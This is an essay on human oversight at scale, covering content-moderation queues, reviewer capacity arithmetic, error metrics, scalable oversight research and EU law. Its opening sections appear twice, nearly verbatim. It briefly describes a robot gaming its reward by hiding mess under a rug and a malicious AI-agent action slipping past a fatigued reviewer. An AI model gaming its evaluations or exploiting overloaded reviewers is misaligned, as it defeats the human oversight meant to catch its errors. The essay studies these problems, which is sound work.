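# Human oversight when reviewers become fewer and the volume of cases grows

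## How review at scale works and what scalable oversight means

Human review means that a person looks at an individual case and approves, rejects or corrects it. Patent offices, courts, scientific journals and social media platforms all depend on it. Lawmakers now rely on it for artificial intelligence too, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to monitor high-risk AI systems and deal with anomalies. Review works only if the reviewers have time to look at the cases. Review capacity is the number of cases that the available reviewers can judge with proper care in a given time. Organisations have repeatedly had more cases than their review capacity, either because volume rose or because they cut or lost staff.

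Much of the experience with reviewer shortages comes from content moderation, which checks posts, videos and comments against a platform's rules and the law. The largest platforms handle billions of posts a day with thousands of reviewers, so software has to do most of the checking, and the interesting question is which cases still reach a person.

### One case, from detection to quality check

Suppose someone on Facebook posts an insult about a classmate. According to the account that Meta, Facebook's owner, gave in November 2024, software checks the post when it goes up. Most posts clearly break the rules or clearly do not, and the software settles those alone. An insult is harder to judge, because the same words can be bullying or a joke between friends. Meta's *How review teams work* lists bullying among the cases that the software passes to people who know the language and the subject.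 Another user may also report the post. Even then a person may never see it, since the software can settle reports too, by acting on the post or leaving it alone. This sorting of cases into those that software decides, those that go to a person and those left untouched is called triage.

If the insult does go to a person, it becomes a "job", the term used in *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), Facebook's own description of its queueing system. Two users who report the same post at different times create two jobs. Each job enters a queue of similar jobs, such as suspected hate speech from one market. Meta ranks jobs by how severe the harm could be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule, rather than by order of arrival. The reviewer who opens the job can declare the post harmless, pass it to a colleague or specialist, or take it down. Some jobs take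 a few seconds and others many minutes.

An author whose post is removed can appeal for a second review, but few do. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) reports that less than 3% of video removals were appealed. Appeals therefore cannot serve as the quality check, so platforms run a separate one. Meta's *Precision* describes how staff sample content the company acted on and label each item afresh, sometimes with two people per item and a third to break ties. Cases drawn at random and carefully judged like this form an audit sample. A sample of removed posts can reveal only wrong removals, so Facebook also samples what users saw. Facebook (2019) explained that a post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter that sample than a post with one view.

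The people in this system do three jobs. They decide cases. Their decisions also train the software, and Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* says that reviewers record which policy a post violates so that the algorithms can learn from the label. Their judgements also reveal the software's mistakes. According to YouTube, reviewers clear millions of videos every quarter that its systems had flagged. Makhijani and colleagues note that Facebook's managers have to divide reviewer hours between labelling for training and enforcing the rules. A platform that loses reviewers therefore loses decisions immediately and training data more gradually. It may also be unable to tell how much worse its software has become, because the same people supplied the measurements.

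### The arithmetic of a shortage

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives the condition for real review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of cases in a period, L is the reviewer time that one case needs at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. For example, a platform with 250 reviewers who can each judge 200 cases a day has a daily capacity of 50,000. If 60,000 cases arrive each day, the backlog grows by 10,000 a day. After thirty days it reaches 300,000, which is six days' work for the entire staff, so a new case at the end of the line waits six days. Hiring enough people to handle 60,000 cases a day only stops the growth. To clear the backlog in another thirty days, the platform needs capacity for 70,000 a day.

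Delays become serious well before capacity runs out, because cases arrive in bursts. The simplest queue model has one reviewer, random arrivals at a steady average rate, and reviews of randomly varying length. Its key quantity is utilisation, written ρ, the share of the reviewer's time that cases fill. The average time a case spends in the system, waiting and review together, is

T = S / (1 − ρ)

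where S is the average time for one review. With a two-minute review, T is 20 minutes at 90% utilisation, 40 minutes at 95% and 200 minutes at 99%. What matters is the idle share, since idle time is what absorbs a burst: cutting it from 10% to 5% doubles the delay. At 100% the formula no longer gives a finite answer, and the backlog grows without limit.

Facebook's queues break the model's assumptions. Arrival rates change over time, capacity does not match them, and nobody knows how severe a post is until someone has reviewed it. Makhijani and colleagues therefore built a simulator. In one of their examples, a group of reviewers in Texas with 1,660 hours available takes over an additional queue, which raises its workload from 1,601 to 1,653 hours and its utilisation from 96.4% to 99.6%. Average turnaround rises from 189 seconds to 1,343, about seven times as long for 3% more work. The simple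 formula would have predicted a rise of a little over eightfold, so it is a decent guide to how delays grow with utilisation even where its assumptions fail. A manager who sees reviewers busy 96% of the time would therefore be wrong to conclude that they could take on slightly more work without much longer delays.

Over longer periods, the growth rate matters most. Naito calculates that if the load grows by 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays the same, doubling the staff postpones the shortage by 2.6 years.

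### Five ways to absorb a shortage

When V × L exceeds C, cases wait, reviewers hurry, cases go unreviewed, machines decide, or the organisation limits what comes in. At least one of these will happen even if nobody chooses which. These responses produce different mistakes. Under-enforcement is failing to act against material that breaks the rules, and over-enforcement is acting against material that breaks none.

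Delays in review mostly cause under-enforcement. A harmful post keeps collecting views while it sits in a queue, and Facebook lists the time review takes among four reasons why people see such content. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System (2024)* likewise notes that delay can worsen the harm from hate speech. Ranking cases by severity and spread limits the damage by making less urgent cases wait longer. When the waiting case is an appeal, delay causes over-enforcement instead, because a wrongly removed post stays down.

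Hurried reviewers make both kinds of mistake, and I would expect the balance to depend on which decision takes less effort.

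## How review at scale works and what scalable oversight means

Human review means that a person looks at an individual case and approves, rejects or corrects it. Patent offices, courts, scientific journals and social media platforms all depend on it. Lawmakers now rely on it for artificial intelligence too, as in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people be able to monitor high-risk AI systems and deal with anomalies. Human review works only if reviewers have time to look at the cases. Review capacity is the number of cases that the available reviewers can judge carefully in a given time. Organisations have repeatedly had more cases than this, either because volume rose or because they cut or lost staff.

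Much of the experience with reviewer shortages comes from content moderation, the checking of posts, videos and comments against a platform's rules and the law. The largest platforms handle billions of posts a day with thousands of reviewers, so software does most of the checking and people review only a small part of the material.

### One case, from detection to quality check

Triage is the sorting of cases into those that a machine decides, those that go to a person and those that stay untouched. Suppose someone on Facebook posts an insult about a classmate. According to the account that Meta, Facebook's owner, gave in November 2024, software checks the post when it goes up. Most posts clearly break the rules or clearly do not, and the software settles those alone. An insult is harder to judge because the same words can be bullying or a joke between friends. Meta's *How review teams work*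 gives bullying as an example of a case that the software passes to people who know the language and the subject. Another user may also report the post, but the software can settle that report without a person, either by acting or by leaving the post alone.

If the insult goes to a person, it becomes a "job", the term used in *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), Facebook's description of its queueing system. Two users who report the same post at different times create two jobs. Each job enters a queue of similar ones, such as suspected hate speech from one market. Meta ranks jobs by how severe the harm could be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule, rather than simply in order of arrival. The reviewer can declare the post harmless, pass it to a colleague or specialist, or take it down. A job can take anywhere from a few seconds to many minutes.

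When a platform removes a post, its author can appeal to have the decision reviewed, but few do. YouTube reported in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) that less than 3% of video removals were appealed. Appeals therefore cannot serve as the quality check, so platforms run a separate one. Meta's *Precision* describes how staff sample content the company acted on and label each item from scratch, sometimes with two people per item and a third to break ties. Cases drawn at random and judged carefully in this way form an audit sample. A sample of removed posts can show only wrong removals, so Facebook also samples what users saw. A post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter that sample than a post with one (Facebook, 2019).

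Reviewers in this system decide cases, and their decisions are also used to train the software and measure its mistakes. According to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*, reviewers record which policy a post violates so that the algorithms can learn from the label. YouTube reports that every quarter its reviewers clear millions of videos that its systems had flagged. Makhijani and colleagues note that Facebook's managers have to divide reviewer hours between labelling for training and enforcing the rules. A platform that loses reviewers therefore loses decisions immediately and training data more gradually. It may also no longer know how much worse its software has become, because the same people supplied the measurements.

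### The arithmetic of a shortage

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the condition for real review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of cases in a period, L is the reviewer time each case needs at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. For example, a platform with 250 reviewers who can each judge 200 cases a day can handle 50,000 cases a day. If 60,000 arrive each day, the backlog grows by 10,000 a day. After thirty days it reaches 300,000, and a new case at the end of the line waits six days. Hiring enough people to handle 60,000 a day only stops the growth. To clear the backlog in another thirty days, the platform needs capacity for 70,000 a day.

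Delays become serious well before capacity runs out, because cases arrive in bursts. The simplest queue model has one reviewer, random arrivals at a steady average rate, and reviews of randomly varying length. Its key quantity is utilisation, written ρ, the share of the reviewer's time that cases fill. The average time a case spends in the system, waiting and review together, is

T = S / (1 − ρ)

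where S is the average time for one review. With a two-minute review, T is 20 minutes at 90% utilisation, 40 minutes at 95% and 200 minutes at 99%. What matters is the idle share, since idle time is what absorbs a burst, and cutting it from 10% to 5% doubles the time in the system. At 100% the formula no longer gives a finite answer.

Facebook's queues do not meet the model's assumptions. Arrival rates change over time, capacity does not match them, and nobody knows how severe a post is until someone has reviewed it. Makhijani and colleagues therefore built a simulator. In one of their examples, a group of reviewers in Texas with 1,660 hours available takes over an additional queue, and its workload rises from 1,601 to 1,653 hours. Utilisation rises from 96.4% to 99.6%, and average turnaround rises from 189 seconds to 1,343, about seven times as long for 3% more work. The simple formula would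 have predicted a rise of a little over eightfold, so it is a decent guide to how delays grow even where its assumptions fail. A manager would be wrong to assume that reviewers who are busy 96% of the time can take on slightly more work without much longer delays.

Over longer periods, the growth rate of the load matters more than a one-time increase in capacity. Naito calculates that if the load grows by 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays the same, doubling capacity postpones the shortage by only 2.6 years.

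### Five ways to absorb a shortage

When V × L exceeds C, cases wait, reviewers hurry, cases go unreviewed, machines decide, or the organisation limits what comes in. At least one of these happens even if nobody chooses it. These responses produce different mistakes. Under-enforcement is failing to act against material that breaks the rules, and over-enforcement is acting against material that breaks none.

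Delays in review mostly cause under-enforcement, because a harmful post keeps collecting views while it sits in a queue. Facebook lists the time review takes among four reasons why people see such content. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) likewise notes that delay can worsen the harm from hate speech. Ranking cases by severity and spread limits the damage by making less urgent cases wait longer. Delays in appeals cause over-enforcement instead, because innocent authors' posts stay down.

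Hurried reviewers can wrongly approve or wrongly reject, and which error is more common probably depends on which decision takes less effort. In patent offices, granting is easier. Naito cites evidence that when promotion leaves examiners fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more, and the patents they grant are less often valid. People who review the actions of AI coding agents are also biased towards approval. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a guard program that sends five actions a day to its human reviewer with one that sends five hundred. With five hundred, the reviewer is tired by the three-hundredth harmless request and clicks "approve" by habit, so a malicious action late in the stream gets through. In the paper's demonstration, safety was highest when the guard escalated only some of the actions.

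Dropping cases produces under-enforcement that is easy to overlook, since nobody records a decision. Sometimes the drop is deliberate. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) models it as an admission decision, in which the system determines whether a person will review each new post at all. Cases can also be dropped by accident, when reviewers never reach a low-priority queue because they always have more urgent work. The harm depends on how cases are ranked. Dropping reports about trivial or plainly harmless posts does little harm, and Meta says many of the user reports that once took up the vast majority of its reviewers' time were of this kind.

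When software moderates posts, the operator can choose which kind of error it makes more often. The software gives each post a score and acts on those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also removes more posts that break no rules. YouTube, which lost much of its review capacity in 2020, described this choice and opted to remove too much rather than too little.

Limiting intake protects the quality of each decision but disadvantages people whose cases nobody considers. In 2025, the preprint server arXiv stopped accepting computer-science review and position papers that had not passed peer review, and in 2026 it limited each submitter to two submissions a month. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, stopped paying outsiders who reported security flaws because, as LWN reported, they were receiving too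 many worthless AI-assisted reports. Researchers who report real flaws therefore lose the reward too. Social media platforms can hardly limit posts in this way, since their business depends on them.

An organisation can at least decide in advance which of these it will accept. In guidance for the Australian government on systems of AI agents, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer. Above it, the organisation must slow the agents' work, pause the less important agents or add reviewers. The limit is meant to keep reviewers from hurrying, which is what happens when nobody decides what to do.

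### Counting the errors

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts break the rules and that a platform removes 120 posts, with these results:

| | Breaks a rule | Breaks no rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Left up | 20 | 9,860 | 9,880 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all posts that break the rules, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of removed posts that broke a rule, 80 of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the platform caught, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the platform removed, 40 of 9,900, or 0.4%. Low precision means over-enforcement, and low recall means under-enforcement.

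"Accuracy" in the everyday sense, the share of all decisions that were right, is nearly useless here. The platform in the table scores 99.4%, but one that removed nothing would score 99%. This matters legally because the EU's Digital Services Act obliges platforms to report indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation but doesn't define the word. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argue for reading it as precision and recall in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*. A single summary figure doesn't show whether a platform's errors are wrong removals, which interfere with someone's freedom of expression, or misses, which leave harmful material in place.

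The overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that the platform reverses, is easier to obtain but also easier to misread. If 12 of the 120 authors appeal and 6 win, the overturn rate is 50%, although only a third of the removals were wrong. The rate depends on who appeals, and it leaves out the 20 missed posts. The share of removed content that software finds before users report it also leaves out missed violations. For hate speech on Facebook, that share rose from 23.6% to over 97%, but Facebook (2021) itself warned of this omission and called prevalence the most important metric.

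Recall is the hardest of these to measure, because someone has to find the violations that everyone missed. Wei and colleagues point out that it can be calculated from prevalence. Prevalence multiplied by the number of posts gives the total number of violations, and recall is the number caught divided by that total. Wrong removals must be subtracted from the number caught, or the table above would give a recall of 120%. The calculation also needs prevalence as a share of posts, whereas Facebook publishes it as a share of views. Estimating prevalence takes a lot of labelling. If one post in a thousand breaks a rule, a random sample of 10,000 contains about ten violations, too few for a firm estimate. Wei and colleagues reduce the labelling by using a classifier to sort posts into groups and sampling from each group, but people still have to label the sample.

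### Too difficult to judge, or too plentiful

AI safety researchers faced the same scarcity when training AI systems and called the problem scalable oversight. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) use the term for the problem of getting safe behaviour when the true objective takes too much time or effort to evaluate often. Their example is an imaginary cleaning robot whose designers want an office that would satisfy the user after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so the robot learns from signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot that hides the mess under a rug does well on those signals. One remedy the paper discusses is to have a person evaluate a small share of the robot's work and train a model to predict the verdict on the rest. A moderation classifier trained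 on reviewers' decisions works in much the same way.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define the term differently, as the supervision of systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. To study this before such systems exist, they use an experimental design called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task at which a model is better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants, who represent people supervising a system that knows more than they do, try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts mark the result at the end.

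The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both the cost of frequent evaluation and the complexity of what people must evaluate as sources of the scalable oversight problem. These two sources call for different remedies. When there is too much output, reviewers can judge any single item but don't have time to judge them all. More reviewers help, and so does sampling, since carefully checking a few thousand random items gives a fair estimate of the error rate across millions. If the output is too difficult to evaluate, a thousand reviewers may all miss the same flaw, and sampling helps little because nobody can mark the sample correctly. Reviewers then need help with the judgement itself. One proposal is debate, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them.

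A lack of time can make an easy case difficult. In one of the two tasks that Bowman and colleagues used, participants answered questions about a story of about 5,000 words. An educated adult can read the story in 15 to 30 minutes and then answer, but the participants had only five minutes, so they had to depend on the model.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, think the volume of AI-written code and experiments threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. They know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output. Online platforms have spent years reviewing large volumes of posts and videos, so their record is relevant, although judging a post is a much smaller task than judging a research project.

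There are two main responses to a shortage of reviewers. One is to match human capacity to the volume of cases by adding reviewers and, where that is not enough, limiting intake. Naito, who emphasises limiting intake, objects to handing the checking to AI because the AI would itself need to be checked, and a person who signs off on its verdicts certifies work that nobody reviewed. The other response is to let AI do most of the reviewing and keep people for audits and for severe, novel or ambiguous cases, much as Meta describes its own system. Hardly anyone proposes a system with no automation or no people, so the dispute is largely about facts: how far quality fell when platforms lost reviewers, whether automated triage is accurate enough when violations are rare, whether AI assistance improves reviewers' judgement or only steers it, and whether people who see only the cases the machine passes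 on keep the skill to judge them.

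## The case for keeping human reviewers in step with the volume of cases

Most defenders of human review object to cuts, and few say how many reviewers they want. When TikTok planned in 2025 to cut more than 400 trust and safety jobs in London, British unions and online safety campaigners asked a parliamentary committee to investigate. They called for "robust human-led content moderation standards" in their open letter, the TUC's *Unions and online safety campaigners call on MPs to stop TikTok*. During an earlier round of cuts, John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union had said that TikTok works because moderators keep its content safe, according to TBIJ's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024).

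The unions have jobs to protect, but their members also see what the software misses. Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that TikTok removed 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, more than 97% of them with automated detection. Up to 5.6 million videos were therefore removed without it in three months. Lynda Ouazar, a former TikTok moderator, calls moderators the platform's "front line".

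The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argued early in the pandemic that platforms' new automated moderation should be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), by two of the group's writers, accepted that it would not be temporary. The remaining dispute is over how many people should work alongside the software and what they should work on.

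### Four reasons for keeping people

Some decisions depend on local language and context. In 2018, anti-Muslim posts in Sinhala spread on Facebook in Sri Lanka during riots in which three people reportedly died. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, by the digital rights network APC, reports that a consultancy hired by Meta later found that Facebook had "only two resource persons" to review Sinhala content. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety Commissioner Julie Inman Grant, raised a similar concern about X, which had cut its trust and safety staff and kept no public policy staff in Australia. In *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, she said that platforms need to understand the cultural context of Australian communities to tackle harm there. Young First Nations people are three times as likely as other young Australians to experience hate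 speech online, and X had stopped formally consulting First Nations organisations once its local staff were gone.

Two reviewers could not have kept up with the Sinhala posts on Facebook, and fifty more English speakers would not have helped. Each market needs reviewers who know the local language and context, and how many it needs depends on how many of its cases require that knowledge. Current AI models handle far more languages than the software of 2018 did, so the case for human reviewers now depends more on their knowledge of local context than on their language skills.

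Someone must also be answerable for a decision. Naito (2026) points out in *The Supervision Paradox* that no major jurisdiction treats AI systems as legal persons, so liability stays with people and companies. A reviewer who has to approve more cases than anyone could check then becomes what the researcher Madeleine Elish called a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they don't really control. It is unfair to hold reviewers responsible without giving them time to check the cases. But a company can be liable for a decision that no employee saw, so answerability alone doesn't require a person to review every case.

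People are also needed to measure the machines. A moderation classifier's error rate is usually the share of its decisions that differ from careful human judgement. People disagree about hard cases, which limits how precisely anyone can measure a classifier on them. In May 2023 a Pakistani news outlet shared a video on Facebook of a politician telling parliament that public officials, himself included, should hang. Meta's software flagged it 45 times as possible incitement. One human reviewer found a violation and another found none, so policy experts had to settle the question, and they decided the video could stay. A second or third opinion helps but takes more reviewer time. The audit sample has to grow with the number of languages and rules to audit, but not with the number of posts, so the need to measure classifiers is more a reason to keep a skilled permanent staff than to expand the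 staff in proportion to the posts.

Finally, human reviewers have to take over when automated systems fail. Classifiers do worse on material unlike their training data, such as the slang and images of a new conflict. A platform cannot recruit and train moderators in the week the conflict starts, so it needs some in reserve, even though the extra capacity looks wasteful on an ordinary day. The size of the reserve should depend on which failures the organisation wants to be able to handle.

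### How review becomes nominal

The argument for tying the number of reviewers to the volume of cases is that, according to Naito, review becomes nominal when volume outgrows them: reviewers keep approving cases and the institution appears to function, but nobody is really checking.

When cases increase but the number of reviewers doesn't, reviewers can miss many more errors while still catching as many as before. Suppose a patent office receives 10,000 applications a month, 2% have a serious flaw, and examiners with enough time detect 80% of the flaws. They catch 160 and miss 40. Now suppose applications double, the staff stays the same, and examiners detect only 40% of the flaws because they have half as much time for each application. They still catch 160 but miss 240, six times as many as before. A manager who counts only the flaws caught would not notice the increase.

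Detection need not fall in exact proportion to time, and Naito presents the model as an uncalibrated hypothesis. But other researchers describe the same decline in the oversight of AI agents. Reid and colleagues call it "oversight saturation". Reviewers tire of repeated requests, come to trust the output, and stop forming their own view of the task. This can happen long before any visible failure.

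### Hiring to match the volume

The most direct way to keep up is to hire more reviewers. For this to work indefinitely, review capacity has to grow at the same percentage rate as the caseload. If the caseload grows by 30% a year and each case takes as long as before, an organisation with 1,000 reviewers will need almost 14,000 after ten years.

The first objection to adding reviewers as cases grow is cost. The unions answer that TikTok's revenue in the UK and Europe had grown by 40%, according to the company's accounts. That is a fair reply for a platform that earns more as people post more, but it doesn't help a patent office or a volunteer-run preprint server, where AI lets people submit more without bringing in the money to check their submissions.

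Effective oversight can also become more expensive as a system improves, even if the number of cases stays the same. When the system is nearly always right, its supervisor spends the day confirming correct answers and needs more pay or better incentives to stay alert. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* warns that organisations that ignore this either overpay for supervision or quietly lose it.

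The other serious objection concerns the reviewers. In Ouazar's account, they see material involving child sexual exploitation, rape, terrorism, self-harm and animal abuse. Platforms outsource much of this work to countries with lower wages and weaker protections. Moderators there and in richer countries are poorly paid and work fast, under quotas and close surveillance. Griffin and Stallman (2024), in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement*, doubt that having such a worker glance at a disputed post serves anyone's dignity. They would prefer fewer moderators, with better pay and training, who study a sample of decisions closely.

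Unions agree with much of this diagnosis. In their letter about TikTok, they objected to moving the work to people in Kenya or the Philippines on "poverty pay". They want better conditions and the right to organise, which would reduce some of the harm. Hiring more staff for the same volume would allow lower quotas and reduce each person's exposure. But somebody would still have to watch the material, and better pay doesn't make a video of a rape less disturbing. The case for hiring is therefore weakest for graphic material that software can recognise reliably, and stronger for disputes about meaning, such as the one over the Pakistani speech.

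### Limiting the volume to what people can check

An organisation that cannot hire reviewers fast enough can accept fewer cases. In November 2025, SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, stopped accepting most papers on AI topics for about three months. Its director wrote in *SocArXiv releases AI policy* (Cohen, 2026) that the pause was partly meant to ease the pressure on moderators.

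Naito proposes explicit limits of this kind for fields where errors do grave harm, no mechanical check can settle whether an answer is correct, and anyone may submit. The limits are meant to give institutions time to adapt. To find out how much its reviewers can handle, an institution compares their daily workload with their mistakes. It sets the limit below the point where mistakes begin to rise, and occasionally plants errors to see whether reviewers still catch them. How much a submission counts against the limit depends on features that a computer can count, such as the claims and pages in a patent application. Anyone who wants to submit more than the ordinary allowance must wait, and an identified person must do the waiting. The proposal uses waiting time instead of a fee because rich applicants could simply pay a fee.

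The European Patent Office already uses a milder measure, charging extra for each claim beyond the fifteenth. The number of claims fell after it introduced such fees in 2008. A stricter limit proved politically difficult in the United States, where the patent office issued a rule in 2007 limiting applicants to 25 claims as of right, then withdrew it in 2009 after opponents challenged it in court.

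If demand keeps growing and capacity doesn't, an office that limits its reviewers' load must either admit a shrinking share of submissions or let the backlog grow without end. Naito replies that an overloaded office rations review anyway, through delay and carelessness, and that published rules are a better way to ration it. In simulations with assumed growth rates, the full scheme postponed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening supervision alone. In most of the simulations, the scheme lost that advantage if submitters learned to get round the scoring within about six years.

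The idea applies more easily to AI that an organisation runs itself, since the organisation controls how much the system produces. In *The Supervision Paradox*, Naito proposes daily caps on each reviewer's cases, a ban on approving cases in batches, and approval screens that deliberately slow people down. Naito concludes that autonomous AI use in high-risk fields should shrink as AI becomes more capable, because more capable systems produce more for people to check.

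This is the most contestable part of the case, because holding AI to human speed may do more harm than good if AI makes fewer mistakes than people. Naito answers with an example in which AI triples the number of applications to an agency and better screening halves the agency's error rate. Harmful approvals still rise by half, because 3 × ½ = 1.5. But the example leaves out the benefits. If the applications are for medicines, three times as many may also mean many more useful drugs, which a cap would delay. Limiting output makes most sense where wrong approvals do great damage and there is little benefit in approving more applications.

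### What European law requires

Two European laws reflect the view that people must stay involved. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act lets users challenge a platform's moderation decisions, including decisions to leave a post up. The first decision can be fully automatic, but under Article 20(6), platforms must decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and may not rely solely on automated means.

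Griffin and Stallman argue that the law does not require a person to look at every complaint, although that is the natural way to read it. They say the word "supervision" leaves room for a higher-level role, and that Recital 58, part of the law's explanatory preamble, makes complaint-handling systems subject to human review without mentioning each complaint. If a platform receives a million complaints a month and each takes five minutes to review, it needs about 600 full-time staff to review them all, but only about six to carefully review a random 10,000. Griffin and Stallman would make an exception for people who lose their whole account, most of whom they think should be able to reach a human representative.

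Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine, but not ordinary content moderation. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, staying aware of automation bias, overriding their output and stopping them. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when one's own judgement would have been better.

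Article 14 does not apply yet. EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I.

Neither law sets a ratio of reviewers to cases. The nearest thing is a rule in Article 14 for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This combines proportional staffing with limited output, because the checking work grows with the number of matches, and matches have to wait if there are too few checkers. National or EU law can waive the rule for police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

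Elsewhere, oversight only has to be "commensurate with the risks". A fixed ratio of reviewers to cases would be crude, since one case takes seconds and another takes hours. But if there is no ratio, a company can appoint a trained overseer with a stop button and then triple that person's caseload without clearly breaking a rule. Whether it has complied depends on how regulators test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. The overloaded reviewer would probably pass a checklist, but an experiment with planted errors could show at what caseload they stop catching them, which would give a ratio for that task.

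*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that such policies can do harm. Ben Green surveyed 41 of them and found that they assume people can judge when an algorithm is wrong, although the evidence indicates that people can't. He argues that requiring oversight gives agencies a false sense of security about adopting faulty algorithms, and lets agencies and their suppliers shift the blame to the person who signed off.

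More staff would meet part of this criticism. *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025) quotes Green as saying that overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases. But people can defer to a machine even when they have time, so proportional staffing may be necessary for good oversight but is not sufficient. Green would instead put the burden on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one, produce evidence that the planned human oversight works, and submit both to public review. For a benefits office, that evidence would have to come from reviewers working at the caseload they will face in practice.

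## The case for moving most review to AI

Companies that want AI to do most of the reviewing point first to the volume of material. People posted hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). A reviewer who judges 200 items a day gets through about 13,000 in a quarter, so every 100 billion items would need almost eight million reviewers. Defenders of human review want people to see only the doubtful cases, but if even one item in a hundred is doubtful, 100 billion items would still need about 77,000 reviewers. Meta's outside contractors number in the thousands, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI*.

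Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely less on those contractors. It plans to introduce more advanced AI systems over a few years, once they consistently perform better than its current methods. TBIJ reported that TikTok's managers had made a similar case in a 2024 email to staff about job cuts, which said technology would bring "greater accuracy, consistency, and scalability".

### What AI offers that hiring does not

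A platform whose model works in the local language can run more copies of it during a crisis such as the 2018 riots in Sri Lanka. Meta says its newer systems work in the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and can pick up regional slang, code words and emoji meanings.

A platform can also apply a new rule faster with AI than with human reviewers. According to Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Meta's policy teams take several months to turn a rule into a few thousand reliable labels for training data. The teams label a few hundred examples themselves, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who each need several rounds of correction. With a language model, a platform can edit a sentence in the written policy and apply the new version to the next post.

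The claim that machines apply rules evenly is only partly right. Human reviewers do differ, like the two who disagreed about the Pakistani politician's speech, and some take longer than others to absorb a change. But *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that even minor changes in a policy's wording or layout can alter a model's decision on the same post, so an editor tidying a paragraph could unintentionally change thousands of outcomes. A model's answers can also vary between runs. When Liu and colleagues ran one six times on each of 677 examples, with the randomness deliberately raised, its answers conflicted on 61.

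Uniform decisions also make mistakes more widespread, because a software fault affects everyone at once, while a reviewer who misunderstands a rule affects only one queue. At the end of 2025 a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrong removals on Meta's platforms, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

The argument is strongest for disturbing material, because automation removes some of the exposure, while hiring more reviewers only spreads it among more people. Meta wants AI to take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, and TikTok's executives say their staff watch 60% fewer graphic videos since automated systems arrived, as DESIblitz reported. Even someone who thinks people judge better than AI might accept a few more mistakes to spare reviewers from watching this material.

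Software can also detect violations that a careful person would miss. In one of Meta's examples, someone logs in to an account from a new location, changes the password and edits the profile. Each step looks harmless to a reviewer, but together they indicate that the account has been stolen.

### How a language model applies a written policy

Older moderation classifiers learn from thousands of examples that people have labelled as safe or unsafe. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier has to infer the policy from the labels, so developers must retrain it when the policy changes. OpenAI now also offers models that take the policy itself as an input.

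Liu and colleagues at Meta describe a prompt with three parts: an instruction, the policy and the content. For the insult about a classmate, the content would be the post plus context such as the author's username, profile text, country, follower count and recent posts. The instruction tells the model to apply the rules one at a time. The model might first decide whether the post is about a private individual, then whether it degrades that person or is a joke between friends. It writes out its reasoning and ends with a yes or no for each rule and for the post as a whole.

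The platform also needs a confidence score for each of the model's answers. A language model produces text by giving each possible next word a probability, so developers can use the probability of "yes" as the score. They then set the threshold for automatic action by testing the model on cases with known answers. With a second, lower threshold, the platform can send posts that score between the two to a person.

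The raw score is a poor guide in models that reason first. By the time the model reaches its verdict, the reasoning has usually settled the matter, so the probability of "yes" is nearly always close to 0 or 1, even for a borderline post. Liu and colleagues' remedy is to run the model several times and average the results. This estimates

P(y | q) = Σᵣ P(y | r, q) × P(r | q)

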